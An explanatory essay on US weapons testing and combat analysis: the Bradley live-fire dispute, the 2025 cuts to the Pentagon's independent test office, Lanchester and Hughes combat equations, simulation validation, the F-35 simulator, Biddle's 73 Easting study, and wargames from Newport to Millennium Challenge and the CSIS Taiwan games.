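The Bradley infantry vehicle helped bring about the 1983 law, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025). The Army did not have a fully developed test programme for the Bradley until late in the vehicle's development. A second dispute, in the mid-1980s, was about what would happen to soldiers inside a Bradley when it was hit.

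The Army fired anti-armour weapons at the Bradley to test how vulnerable it was. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1986) concluded that the first phase did not realistically show the vehicle's vulnerability or the likely casualties, partly because the Army had set conditions that made it look less vulnerable. The official who monitored the tests reported that the Army had avoided catastrophic losses by aiming away from critical areas, and warned that the ammunition stored on board would be a major hazard to the crew. He measured vulnerability mainly by casualties per shot. A count of damaged components can look reassuring even when people would have died. GAO reported in November 1986 that the Army had begun a second phase in March but suspended it during a disagreement with the Pentagon.

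Congress then required realistic live-fire tests of new systems before they go beyond low-rate production, as GAO noted in 1987. In a full test, testers load a complete vehicle with its fuel and explosives and attack it with munitions it would be likely to face in combat. The Secretary of Defense can waive the full test if it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but must offer an alternative plan.

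The law did not guarantee a complete test. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle Test Plans* (1987) found that the Army's live-fire tests would use too few rounds of some munitions the Bradley was likely to face to give statistically significant results. The Army intended to analyse the results with computer models. Its plans for operational tests also left out enemy helicopters and predominantly armoured forces, both of which a vehicle meant to fight the Soviet army could expect to meet.

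Some members of Congress tried unsuccessfully to abolish DOT&E in 1995. Pryor opposed them, citing a remark by Dick Cheney, Secretary of Defense during the Gulf War, that independent testing had saved more lives in that war than perhaps any other initiative.

### The 2025 cuts

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate functions that the law did not require and to reduce its staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (30 June 2026) gives the number of authorised civilian positions before and after.

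| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives a higher starting number for the same cuts, reporting a fall from 126 positions, of which 106 were filled, to 30. GAO's count also ends at 30, so the two differ only in what they include at the start. The most likely explanation is that 126 covers every civilian position, filled or vacant, including some outside the branches in GAO's table. The office lost two-thirds of its positions by the lower count and about three-quarters by the higher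 one. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports a fall from about 94 people to 46, but its figures include uniformed staff, whom GAO leaves out.

DOT&E's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after varying between 237 and 266 from 2021 to 2024. According to Military Times (2026), some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight. Even so, the number of programmes per civilian position rose from about three before the cuts to nearly four in January 2026. Staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, sometimes in fields they did not know, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. Military Times noted that the report identified no case in which this had happened, although a fault that nobody had looked for would not have been recorded.

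Hegseth argued that the office duplicated work and slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the cuts would save $300 million a year. In November 2025 he told the National War College, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Soldiers are also in danger if they go to war without a weapon because its tests are unfinished. The services also still have their own test agencies. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that DOT&E was valuable but burdensome, and that scaling it back might make some sense.

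Others whom the magazine interviewed thought the cuts would remove the one body able to contradict both the services and their contractors. William LaPlante, who ran weapons buying under President Biden, said the services' own testers might lack the clout to get problems fixed. Greg Zacharias, a former chief scientist at DOT&E, suspected that the motive was to push through programmes such as the Golden Dome missile shield. "No testers, no failures", he said. Both men had worked in the system they were defending. The U.S. Code's *10 USC 139*, which established the office, requires its director to have "sufficient professional staff" but sets no number.

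The Army tried to save time with the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which it planned to field in about six and a half years. By the time the programme was cancelled, the Army expected to need ten years, still less than the average of nearly twelve for seven ordinary programmes that GAO examined. The Army bought a rocket launcher, the MLRS, under a similar strategy and fielded it in just over six years. The launcher was simpler because it did not have to find and track moving aircraft, and the plan left time for an operational test of production launchers before full-scale production. Fast programmes can work, but this comparison gives little support to saving time on the operational test, particularly when engineers are joining complicated parts for the first time.

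Many fast programmes now use the middle tier of acquisition, a route that bypasses some of the usual steps. In February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on this route. Its staff fear that the services could use it to avoid operational and live-fire tests.

### Weapons that change after the test

An operational test is evidence about the version the crews used. A gun may stay in service unchanged for decades, but a software update can, within days, change how every missile or aircraft of a type behaves. Pentagon rules require another test after an upgrade that materially alters performance. For software that arrives in increments, they usually call for an assessment before each limited deployment. Someone still has to decide which changes are material, and that gets harder as changes accumulate. If each update has a 5 per cent chance of introducing a serious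 fault that routine checks miss, the chance that ten updates introduce none is about 60 per cent. The updates may also have made the weapon much better, but the original test cannot show that.

The old result is even weaker evidence when a system has components that learn from data. When programmers change a few lines of ordinary code, they can often trace which functions the change affects and retest those. Retraining a neural network, however, alters a large share of its numerical settings. A new version that recognises tanks in snow more reliably may have become worse at telling trucks from launchers in dust. Engineers generally cannot see this by inspecting the settings, so they have to test for it, including in conditions where the previous version did well. A fault they miss is a common-cause failure, because every weapon with that version has it.

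In its annual report, published in March 2026, DOT&E proposes relying less on one large test near the end of development and gathering evidence over a system's whole life, from the contractor's early trials to the first units in service. It would build diagnostics into software so that faults show up early, and run contractor, developmental and operational tests together where possible. Simulations would cover combat conditions that ranges cannot reproduce, as they did for the F-35, provided that testers keep checking them against physical trials. DOT&E also wants better surveys of operators, because a system that works may still exhaust or confuse the people using it.

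This suits software better than a single test, since evidence can arrive as fast as the updates. But DAU warns that combining operational tests with training or exercises increases the risk of missing a significant problem. Contractors' data come from people with an interest in the result, which was the reason for creating an independent office. Analysts who pool results from several versions also have to show that the versions are similar enough to count together, or the larger sample will give false confidence.

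The approach needs specialists and reliable access to data. LaPlante expects demand for these specialists to grow as weapons use more AI. A contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, runs the repository that holds DOT&E's test data. When work on the support contract stopped after the 2025 order, access was disrupted for about two months. GAO has asked whether the Pentagon should have its own repository.

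## Mathematical models and computer simulations of combat

Tests measure how a single weapon or a small unit performs under a few conditions. Analysts put those measurements into a model to estimate the result of a battle that nobody can stage. The model may be a pair of equations or a computer program that tracks every tank. The equations leave out most of what happens in a battle, but they make it easy to see how much the estimate depends on an uncertain input.

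### Lanchester's square law

In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described a fight in which every unit can see and shoot at the enemy, destroys targets at a steady rate, and picks a new target after each kill. Each side's losses per minute then depend on how many enemy units are still firing. If the units on side A have effectiveness 1 and those on side B have effectiveness e, then

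dA/dt = −eB and dB/dt = −A.

Dividing the first equation by the second and integrating shows that A² − eB² stays constant during the fight. If it is positive at the start, side A still has units when side B has none, and if it is negative, side B wins. Numbers count more than effectiveness because an extra unit adds to its side's fire and gives the enemy one more target to destroy.

Suppose 100 units of effectiveness 1 face 70 units with a new weapon of effectiveness e. The larger side's strength is 100² = 10,000 and the smaller side's is 70² × e = 4,900e, so they are equal when e is about 2.04.

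| Effectiveness of the smaller side (e) | Winner | Units the winner has left |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Larger side | about 51 |
| 2.0 | Larger side | about 14 |
| 2.1 | Smaller side | about 12 |
| 2.5 | Smaller side | 30 |

For an untested weapon, the plausible range of e can easily include both values that bring victory and values that bring defeat. If every value between 1.5 and 2.5 is equally likely after testing, the smaller side has a 46 per cent chance of winning. An analyst who used only the average, 2.0, would report a defeat and hide the fact that the odds were nearly even. The invented missile had a kill probability of 0.72 on the test range and about 0.40 counted from launch. A planner who derived e = 2.5 from the first figure would get 1.4 from the second. With e at 1.4, the smaller side would lose its whole force and the enemy would have about 56 units left.

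The result also depends on how the two sides are assumed to fight. If the 70 units arrive as two groups of 35, one after the other, the larger side wins even at e = 2.5, with about 62 units left. Lanchester also considered forces that fire blindly into an area where the enemy is hiding. Such fire hits more when there are more targets, so losses depend on the numbers on both sides, and A − eB stays constant instead. Under this linear law, the two sides are equal at e = 1.43. At e = 1.5, the smaller side wins with about three units left, although it loses badly under the square law. Better testing of the weapon would not show which law to use, and attempts to fit the laws to past battles have had mixed results.

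### Hughes's salvo equation

Warships with missiles do not wear each other down steadily. They fire in a few large salvos, and one salvo can decide the battle. Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, wrote an equation for this. If A ships each fire a accurate missiles at B ships, each defending ship stops d missiles, and h hits disable a ship, then

ships lost = (aA − dB)/h,

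with a minimum of zero and a maximum of B.

Suppose six ships fire 24 accurate missiles at six others, and it takes two hits to disable a ship. The last column of the table shows the average result if the attackers aim four missiles at each ship and the defenders' chance of stopping each missile is independent of whether they stop the others.

| Missiles each ship stops | Missiles that get through | Ships lost (Hughes) | Ships lost if each interception is a matter of chance |
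|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 4.1 |

The last two columns differ because Hughes's equation counts damage rather than individual ships. Six hits are enough to disable three ships, but if each lands on a different ship, they damage six and disable none. In both calculations, a small change in the defence makes a large difference to the outcome.

Suppose one of these ships stops both missiles fired at it in a test. The result is consistent with a ship that can stop two, three or four missiles. According to the equation, these capacities would mean losing the whole fleet, half of it or none of it, respectively. Only a test with more missiles could distinguish these cases, and such tests are expensive.

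The equation also shows the value of firing first. If both fleets can stop three missiles per ship and fire together, each loses three ships. If one fleet fires first, the other has only three ships left to fire back. Those ships' 12 accurate missiles cannot get past six ships that can stop 18, so the first fleet loses nothing. A better radar or a well-placed scout could therefore matter more than a better missile, and tests of the missile would not show this.

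### From equations to simulations

A computer simulation replaces these averages with individual events. At each step the program moves every vehicle and checks whether a hill or smoke blocks its view. It then draws random numbers to decide whether the crew sees a target, hits it and destroys it, using probabilities that come partly from range and operational tests. Analysts run the same battle many times and report the spread of results, which shows how much luck affects the outcome but does not measure errors in the inputs.

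*Estimating Relative Combat Effectiveness Using Simulations* (Evensen, Halsør and Bentsen, 2022) says that the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment relies on simulations because combat data on new technology are scarce and a useful set of equations would usually be too complex to solve directly. When human performance is central, the researchers put people in simulators, in groups of up to a few platoons. One such experiment compared combat vehicles with and without an augmented-reality display. For battalions and brigades, players direct units that the computer partly controls. The researchers used this method to rank five possible structures for Norway's land forces.

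Evensen and colleagues record which types of vehicle killed which in their simulations, but they warn against judging a force by these kills alone, because a unit with few kills may still have delayed the enemy for long enough. They think a simulation can at most provide the probability of broad outcomes, such as success or failure, in a stated mission.

### Validation and the "base of sand"

The Pentagon requires three steps before it uses a simulation in an official test. Verification confirms that the program does what its designers specified. Validation then checks it against real events, and accreditation is an official decision to accept it for a stated use. Accreditation for one use does not carry over to another, because a radar model that is valid over a desert may be wrong over a forest.

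Matching one real result is weak validation. If both sides' kill rates in Lanchester's model are twice as high as they should be, the model still gives the right number of survivors, but the battle ends in half the time. An analyst who checked only the survivors would accept the model, and might then use it to decide how much ammunition to buy or whether reinforcements would arrive in time. Good validation therefore checks parts of the model separately, such as detection ranges, hits and movement, against data that the builders did not use to adjust it.

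In *The Base of Sand Problem*, a 1991 paper for the research organisation RAND, Paul Davis and Donald Blumenthal argued that the Pentagon was relying more on combat models and investing in ways to link them, but showed far too little interest in whether their content was right. Many models, they wrote, stood on a base of sand. They blamed the lack of a serious science of combat and wanted research to measure what modellers were guessing.

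A more detailed model can be less accurate because it needs more inputs that nobody has measured. If ten factors multiply together and each is 20 per cent too high, the result is about six times too high. The detail also makes the model look more convincing and the error harder to find.

Modellers can reply that they often need only to compare two options, and that an error affecting both may cancel out. This defence is reasonable when the options are alike, such as two versions of the same gun, but weaker when they depend on different parts of the model. The Army's and the Congressional Budget Office's simulations of a replacement for the Bradley also compared options, and their results disagreed.

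### The F-35 in the Joint Simulation Environment

Testers used a simulator for the US F-35 stealth fighter because they could not stage the combat conditions they needed on live ranges. The test plan required missions against the modern weapons of near-peer adversaries in realistic numbers. According to DOT&E, the ranges had devices that imitate enemy radar signals, but they lacked some of the newest threats and could not reproduce such dense defences.

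The Pentagon built the Joint Simulation Environment, at a naval air station in Maryland, to test the F-35 against simulated aircraft, missiles and radars. Pilots sit in mock cockpits and fly a digital F-35 that includes the aircraft's own software. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35, had been developing an earlier simulator. In 2015 the programme office moved the work to a government team, which it expected to finish in 2017. The team underestimated the job, and each year the completion date slipped by nearly another year.

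To validate the simulator, the team compared its components and then the whole system with F-35 flight-test data, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal year 2021. The team could check the simulator against aircraft positions and the results of simulated shots, which instruments on the live ranges had recorded. In May 2021, reviewers from Johns Hopkins, Carnegie Mellon and Georgia Tech concluded that the project needed more money and staff.

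The simulator still had 65 known deficiencies when the trials began, according to DOT&E. They affected the models of the F-35, the environment, and friendly and enemy weapons. A committee of senior officials accredited the simulator "with limitations" on 1 September 2023. DOT&E reviewed the workarounds and judged that the tests would be adequate. Pilots then flew all 64 planned trials before the end of the month.

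| Type of trial | Number |
|---|---|
| Defence against enemy aircraft | 11 |
| Defence against cruise missiles | 22 |
| Attacks that combined air combat, strikes on ground targets and destruction of air defences | 31 |
| Total | 64 |

These simulator trials followed 89 live missions and 75 live weapon events, according to Schmidt (2024), who directed DOT&E at the time. DOT&E's *Director's Introduction* notes that they made up the final 42 per cent of the required mission trials. They covered the defences that the ranges could not reproduce. AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test centre, quotes its commander as calling the simulator "the only place" for such complex testing in a secure and realistic setting.

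The flight data are good evidence that the digital F-35 flies and senses much as the real one does in conditions that the test ranges can create. They are weaker evidence that the simulation was accurate in the 64 trials, which were meant to go beyond those conditions. The enemy's side of the simulation depends largely on intelligence about weapons that American pilots have never fought. If that intelligence is wrong about how far away a radar can detect the F-35, the error affects every trial in which the radar appears. This is another common-cause failure, and running more simulated missions would not reveal it.

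The public does not know how well the F-35 did because DOT&E put its findings on effectiveness in a classified report in February 2024. The Pentagon approved full-rate production the following month. Officials also weigh cost, schedules and the lack of an alternative, so the approval does not show that the results were good.

A watchdog group, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), obtained a version of the testing report with the overall conclusions blacked out. POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* found serious problems in the rest. Maintenance trouble had made it hard to launch four aircraft of the same variant together in the live trials. Aircraft that did not meet their stealth requirements flew every sortie by the Air Force's version and 80 per cent of those by the Marines' version, but no Navy aircraft had this fault. POGO opposes the way the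 Pentagon approved the F-35, but it quotes the testers' figures. These figures also matter for the simulator, because a digital F-35 with perfect stealth that is always ready to fly would do better than the real fleet.

The simulator must also be updated as the aircraft changes. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, which covers fiscal year 2025, reports that engineers had planned three iterations of one software version and needed at least thirteen. Testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on it that year, many about functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E expected officials to accredit the digital aircraft matching that version during fiscal year 2027, more than three years after the 64 trials. DOT&E was also concerned that nobody had measured the radar signature of an F-35 in flight since the original tests, although wear and repairs can change it.

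### 73 Easting

Analysts can also simulate a past battle and change one thing at a time. The most thorough attempt recreates one fought on 26 February 1991 near 73 Easting, a map line in the Iraqi desert. During a sandstorm, three troops (companies) of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment, with 68 armoured vehicles, attacked an Iraqi Republican Guard brigade in prepared positions. One troop of 9 tanks and 12 Bradleys hit 69 Iraqi armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. By the end, the Iraqis had lost 113 armoured vehicles. Iraqi fire had destroyed one Bradley and killed one American, and the Americans had lost a second vehicle to friendly fire.

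Results like this surprised analysts, whose published casualty forecasts for the war had all been far too high. Most of them attributed the low losses to either American technology or Iraqi weakness. Biddle (1996) argued in *Victory Misunderstood* that neither explanation was enough alone and that the two factors had multiplied each other's effects.

He began with evidence from outside the simulation. US Marines fought mostly in tanks of 1960s design, without the Army's thermal sights or newest armour, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did, so technology on the ground could not fully explain the low losses. Iraqi incompetence could not fully explain them either, because the Israelis had a similar advantage in skill in 1967 and lost soldiers at more than ten times the rate. Air attack had not removed the opposition, since at least 600 Iraqi tanks survived it in units that fought back.

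The simulation was possible because researchers from the Army, a Pentagon research agency and the Institute for Defense Analyses had reconstructed the battle minute by minute. They surveyed the battlefield soon after the fighting and interviewed participants, then showed them a three-dimensional replay and corrected it where accounts conflicted. Analysts ran the experiments in Janus, a simulation that follows each vehicle and lets chance affect the results.

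Biddle examined two Iraqi mistakes. The Iraqis parked their vehicles behind piles of sand instead of digging them into the ground, and American shells went straight through the sand. Their forward observers also failed to warn the main force. The technologies he examined were thermal sights, which let American crews see through the sandstorm, and control of the air. Weeks of bombing had taught Iraqi crews to stay out of their vehicles, so many were empty when the ground attack came. He also tested a hypothetical American mistake, in which the regiment arrived strung out over about 30 kilometres.

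| Iraqi positions | Warning of the attack | American technology | American formation | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | No | Full | Concentrated | 2 |
| Good | Yes | Full | Concentrated | almost 50 |
| Good | No | Full | Concentrated | 5 |
| Poor | Yes | Full | Concentrated | about 2 |
| Poor | Yes | No thermal sights | Concentrated | 39 |
| Poor | No | No thermal sights | Concentrated | 16 |
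| Poor | No | No thermal sights or air supremacy | Concentrated | 40 |
| Poor | No | Full | Strung out | over 25 |

The first row is the base case, which represents the real battle. Correcting the Iraqi positions alone adds three American losses, and correcting the warning alone adds almost none. If the two effects were additive, the Americans would lose about five vehicles when both were corrected. In the simulation they lost almost 50, while Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30. The ratio of Iraqi to American losses dropped from 43 to about 0.6, although neither side's weapons had changed.

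The Americans could exploit either mistake on its own. Thermal sights gave them a range advantage of more than 1,600 metres in the sandstorm, so they could destroy exposed tanks from a distance even if the crews were ready. If the tanks were well dug in but had no warning, the Americans could get close and destroy them before their crews had climbed in. A defender who avoided both mistakes could keep fully manned tanks below ground level and bring them up to fire only when the Americans were near enough to see, so the long range of the thermal sights was of little use.

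The value of a technology varied with the opponent. Thermal sights saved 14 American vehicles when the Iraqis had neither warning nor good positions, and about 37 when they had warning but poor positions. The strung-out formation raised losses because small groups arrived one after another and could not destroy enough defenders before the surviving defenders saw them. Lanchester's square law gives a similar result when the smaller side arrives in two halves.

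### How far to trust the result

In Janus, every crew has American levels of skill unless the analyst enters a specific mistake. As Biddle acknowledges, the simulated Iraqis therefore shot, coordinated their fire and maintained their vehicles much better than the real ones. The case with almost 50 losses represents a nearly faultless defence with Iraqi equipment, so it does not show that the Republican Guard could have achieved the same result by digging in better and posting better lookouts.

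The base case gave two American losses, close to the one that Iraqi fire caused in the real battle. Biddle takes this as support for the model, but the support is limited because the simulated Iraqis were unrealistically capable, and other errors in the model may have offset that error. The match also cannot confirm the results of the other seven cases, which never happened.

The vehicles also followed their historical routes in every case. A captain who led one of the troops told Biddle that his plan would have been the same in all of them, apart from the strung-out formation. But a commander who saw a third of his vehicles burning might have stopped and called for artillery, whatever his plan, so the largest losses in the table may be too high.

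The Army ran its own simulations of better Iraqi positions and got different results. It assumed that the tanks' hulls were below ground but their turrets always showed, while Biddle assumed a ramp on which a tank could hide completely and drive up to fire. The Army's results looked more like Biddle's cases with one Iraqi mistake corrected. He considers the Army's version only a partial improvement in Iraqi skill, which is fair, since Western armies normally dig such ramps. Even so, the most striking figure in Biddle's study depends on the assumption that the tanks could hide completely.

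Finally, five factors with two settings each make 32 combinations, but Biddle reports only eight. None of the eight includes both a faultless defence and weaker American technology, for instance, so the table cannot show how much thermal sights help against such a defence.

Biddle's *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997) answers differing criticisms of the study. Daryl Press argued that either superior skill or superior technology would have been enough alone. He pointed to the Burqan oil field, where lightly equipped Marines defeated an Iraqi attack without loss, and to the Wadi al-Batin, where he said Iraqi tanks had failed to penetrate the American M1 even at close range. Biddle replied that Press was explaining a one-sided victory, whereas the puzzle was a loss rate far below that of earlier one-sided victories. The Marines at Burqan were mainly defending, which usually brings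 fewer losses than attacking prepared positions. At the Wadi al-Batin, at least 76 Iraqi tanks scored between 4 and 11 hits but still knocked out four M1s by hitting their thinner side or rear armour.

Those answers are convincing. Biddle also cites his simulated losses as evidence against Press, which is less persuasive because a reader who doubts the simulation has no reason to accept its output. Better evidence comes from the Army's training centre in California, where a skilled opposing force with simulated Soviet-type tanks regularly beat units with M1s.

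Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts objected that the whole argument rested on a computer reconstruction of one short battle and neglected air power. Biddle pointed out that the simulation fills about eight of the article's 40 pages and tests a theory he had built from other evidence. That theory includes air power, which led Iraqi crews to leave their vehicles. He argued that bombing had not made the Iraqis incompetent, since they had shown similar weaknesses against Iran, which posed no serious air threat.

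His reply defends the general claim better than it defends the numbers. Several kinds of evidence suggest that a skilled defender can take away much of the advantage of better weapons, but the estimate of almost 50 vehicles lost comes only from Janus and has not been tested in battle.

The study also shows that a model with good weapons data can still mislead. An analyst who ran Janus before the battle without including Iraqi mistakes would probably have forecast losses close to those 50 vehicles, but Iraqi fire actually destroyed only one. Adjusting the model to fit 1991 could make it forecast too few losses against a more skilled enemy. Biddle warned that forces sized by the Gulf War could prove dangerously inadequate against such an enemy. An analyst who doesn't know how skilled the enemy is should therefore run the model for both an unskilled enemy and a skilled one, and report the two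 results separately.

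## Wargames

In Biddle's simulation of 73 Easting, the American vehicles followed their historical routes no matter how many of them were destroyed. In a wargame, the American player could have halted them, and the Iraqi player could have responded.

A wargame has four parts. The scenario sets out who is fighting, where, over what and with which forces. The players command those forces, usually in teams that see only what their own side would know. The rules limit what each unit can do, such as how far a ship can sail in a turn. Adjudication determines what happens when the two sides' moves interact. Methods vary by type of game, according to OpAnalytics' *Rule Areas*, background reading for an Australian military course. In a small seminar game, a facilitator handles the rules. Games on paper maps often use dice and lookup tables, and in large computer games algorithms and databases make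 up most of the rules.

Wargame designers set the figures for an untested weapon before anyone plays. Suppose they give the invented missile a kill probability of 0.40 per launch. In the game, a hundred missiles then destroy about 40 targets. If the enemy's improved countermeasures work, the correct figure is 0.12, and a hundred missiles would destroy about 12. Playing the game can't show which figure is right, because the designers chose the rate at which the missiles destroy targets.

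The game can show how people respond to such a missile. Its owners may fire early for fear of losing their launchers, and the enemy may scatter its ships or attack the launchers first. To find out how much the results depend on the 0.40 figure, the designers have to run the game again at 0.12.

Major decisions can depend on these assumptions. In 2020 General David Berger, commandant of the US Marine Corps, wrote that wargames had helped convince him that modest improvements to the existing force would not be enough, according to the *Journal of Advanced Military Studies*. The Corps then gave up its tanks and invested in anti-ship missiles.

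### The Naval War College games

Between the world wars, the US Naval War College played 136 strategic and operational games, of which *America Adapting* counts 127 as games against Japan. Students played both sides. *Wargaming the Pacific* (Hoover Institution, 2026) reports that the 1923 rulebook ran to 110 pages and that by the 1930s umpires could need 57 minutes to work out three minutes of gunfire.

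Each year ended with a month-long "Big Game", usually based on the Navy's actual war plan. Until 1933 that plan sent the fleet straight across the Pacific to relieve the Philippines. In the 1933 game the Americans won the sea battle, as they usually did, but most of their battleships had underwater damage. The college's evaluator, Captain Van Auken, pointed out that no dry docks were within reach, so the damaged ships would sink at anchor once their pumps stopped, while the Japanese went home for repairs. His report went to the Chief of Naval Operations, who replaced the plan with a step-by-step advance. The naval historian Norman Friedman writes in an essay for the Hoover Institution that the Navy carried out this new plan very successfully in 1943–45.

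Van Auken's conclusion did not depend on accurate figures for Japanese guns. It required only that a long battle would damage some battleships and that the nearest dock was thousands of miles away. Other advice from the college relied more on the rules of the games. When the staff were asked whether heavy cruisers should carry torpedoes, they found that most torpedoes in their games were still on board when the ships sank, so they advised against carrying them. But American intelligence did not know how good Japanese torpedoes were, so the rules did not reflect it. In 1942 Japanese cruisers and destroyers used torpedoes of much longer range to sink Allied ships at night off Guadalcanal.

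A designer could also tilt the result deliberately. William Sims, the college's president after the First World War, used game results to argue that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was a bad deal for the United States. According to Friedman, Sims had made the British guns much more powerful than they really were, and the American fleet did better with the correct numbers.

In 1960 Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the Pacific Fleet, told the college that its students had played the war with Japan in so many ways that nothing in it came as a surprise, "absolutely nothing except the kamikaze tactics". People still quote this as proof that wargames can predict wars. Sea History (2020) observes that he was playing to his audience, and the record contains other surprises:

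- The rules left out lucky hits, so no ship could blow up as the British battlecruiser *Hood* did in 1941.
- The Strategy Bridge reports that American doctrine had never envisaged a submarine blockade of Japan, which the Navy ordered within hours of Pearl Harbor. Friedman did find a couple of pre-war games that explored submarine attacks on shipping.
- Powers uses the night battles off Guadalcanal as an example of a fleet arriving at a fight it did not expect. Night torpedo attacks were common in the games, so the players had foreseen the kind of battle but not how badly it would go.
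- The officers who played Japan were Americans and, Friedman says, "played as Americans".

The better argument for the games is that they educated the officers who later ran the war. Friedman's *Winning a Future War* (2018) argues that gaming contributed enormously, and perhaps decisively, to the Navy's wartime success. Both sides had aircraft in almost every game, so officers who had never flown, such as Raymond Spruance, one of the American commanders at Midway, learned what carriers could do. Another Hoover Institution essay agrees that the games worked mainly through the people who played them. It is hard to say how much the games added, because the same officers also took part in full-scale fleet exercises. Japan's navy gamed heavily too, but CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow* says its games became deterministic. Friedman thinks the Japanese mostly rehearsed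 their own plan and asked what might go wrong, whereas at Newport the side playing the enemy tried to win.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

The dispute over the most contested American wargame was about how freely the enemy could act. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) describes it as the most ambitious and costly military simulation in the country's history. It cost about $250 million, involved 13,500 people and linked 42 computer simulations with live troops, ships and aircraft. Joint Forces Command ran it in July and August 2002 to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning quickly through better information and coordination. In the scenario, set in 2007, an American force called Blue faced Red, a rogue general in a Gulf country. The retired Marine Lieutenant General Paul Van Riper played Red.

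Blue expected to intercept Red's communications, so Van Riper sent sensitive messages by courier and had control towers signal aircraft with lights. Blue already had ships in the Gulf and had issued demands with a deadline of 27 July. Van Riper concluded that Blue was going to attack, so he struck first with missiles and aircraft. According to the National Security Archive (2024), Red used commercial ships and other unconventional means, and defeated the American battle group in ten minutes.

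Van Riper's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) reports that a retired naval officer with 30 years in surface warfare assessed the damage and found that Blue had lost major warships and amphibious ships. The control group, which ran the game, ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper wrote that the group had worked backwards from the smallest number of ships Blue needed to carry on. The Pentagon declassified part of his report in 2024, eleven years after a researcher asked for it.

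From 29 July the exercise director sent orders to Red's forces without going through Van Riper. Controllers planned to switch off an air-defence site near the route of an airborne landing, and they refused Red permission to use chemical weapons. Only Blue could start a fight on land at night. When Blue could not muster enough troops to take four defended islands, the controllers had Red surrender two of them. Blue also failed to find the Red general, so the controllers scripted his location each day until Blue killed him on 9 August.

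At a September press conference, recorded in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, confirmed that Red had sunk the fleet but blamed two problems with the simulation. He said the live ships had to train in fixed lanes close to the American coast, so the software put their simulated counterparts equally close to Red's shore, when they would normally have stayed over the horizon. Staff had also switched off the model of the ships' self-defence weapons because it kept firing at simulated airliners and merchant ships. He explained the later restrictions by saying that the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours, so the troops could not wait for simulated gas to clear. Kernan denied that anyone had rigged the result. He said Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an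 exercise, but granted that many of the complaints were valid from Van Riper's point of view.

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. If Kernan is right about the ships' positions and defences, the sinking is weak evidence about how a real carrier group would fare. Restarting also made sense because thousands of people were waiting to train. But once the controllers were choosing Red's moves, Blue's success could not be evidence that the concept worked against a thinking enemy. U.S. Joint Forces Command still called the event the most extensive and realistic assessment of its concepts to date. In September, Kernan more cautiously said that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward.

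The game also gave Blue weapons that did not yet exist. In the simulation on 27 July, Blue shot down Red ballistic missiles, four of them with THAAD, whose developers were still redesigning the real interceptor after its misses in the 1990s. Blue also fired far more of a new naval interceptor than the Navy expected to own by 2007. Van Riper had commanded Red and was not neutral, but he was right that "absolutely no conclusions should be drawn" from these weapons' success.

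### The CSIS Taiwan games

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, dealt with uncertainty about how weapons would perform by playing the same war repeatedly under different assumptions. For *The First Battle of the Next War* (January 2023), teams played a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times. In most scenarios the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the landing but lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of service members. China also lost heavily. In the scenario where Taiwan fought alone, China won.

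CSIS's wargame designers took some combat rules from past wars and others from theoretical weapons data, such as how many ballistic missiles it takes to cover an airfield. According to CSIS's full report (2023), the same rules applied in every run, which kept umpires from improvising. Teams played a base case with the most likely assumptions three times. Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis* explains that the designers changed one or more of these assumptions in the other 21 runs.

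The base case's most important assumption about a weapon was that the JASSM-ER, a long-range American cruise missile designed for targets on land, could also hit ships at sea. The related Long Range Anti-Ship Missile was scarce, and the Americans used up their stock within about a week. The JASSM-ER gave them thousands of missiles to fire at the landing fleet from a safe distance. When it could not be used against ships, they had to rely on weapons that brought their aircraft closer to Chinese defences, and the fight became longer, with heavier losses. CSIS also tried weaker missile defences on ships. That assumption affects both sides, because a Chinese landing fleet needs such defences as much as an American carrier does. Hughes's salvo equation suggests why a small change could matter so much.

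The skill of the troops was also a guess. The base case assumed that Chinese landing forces were as competent as the Americans of 1944–45, who had years of practice, whereas China has not fought a large opposed landing in decades. In 2022 Mark Cancian, one of the designers, told The Jerusalem Post that China had got ashore in every run so far but could rarely expand its beachhead. If Chinese troops are less skilled than the game assumed, it may overstate how often they would get ashore.

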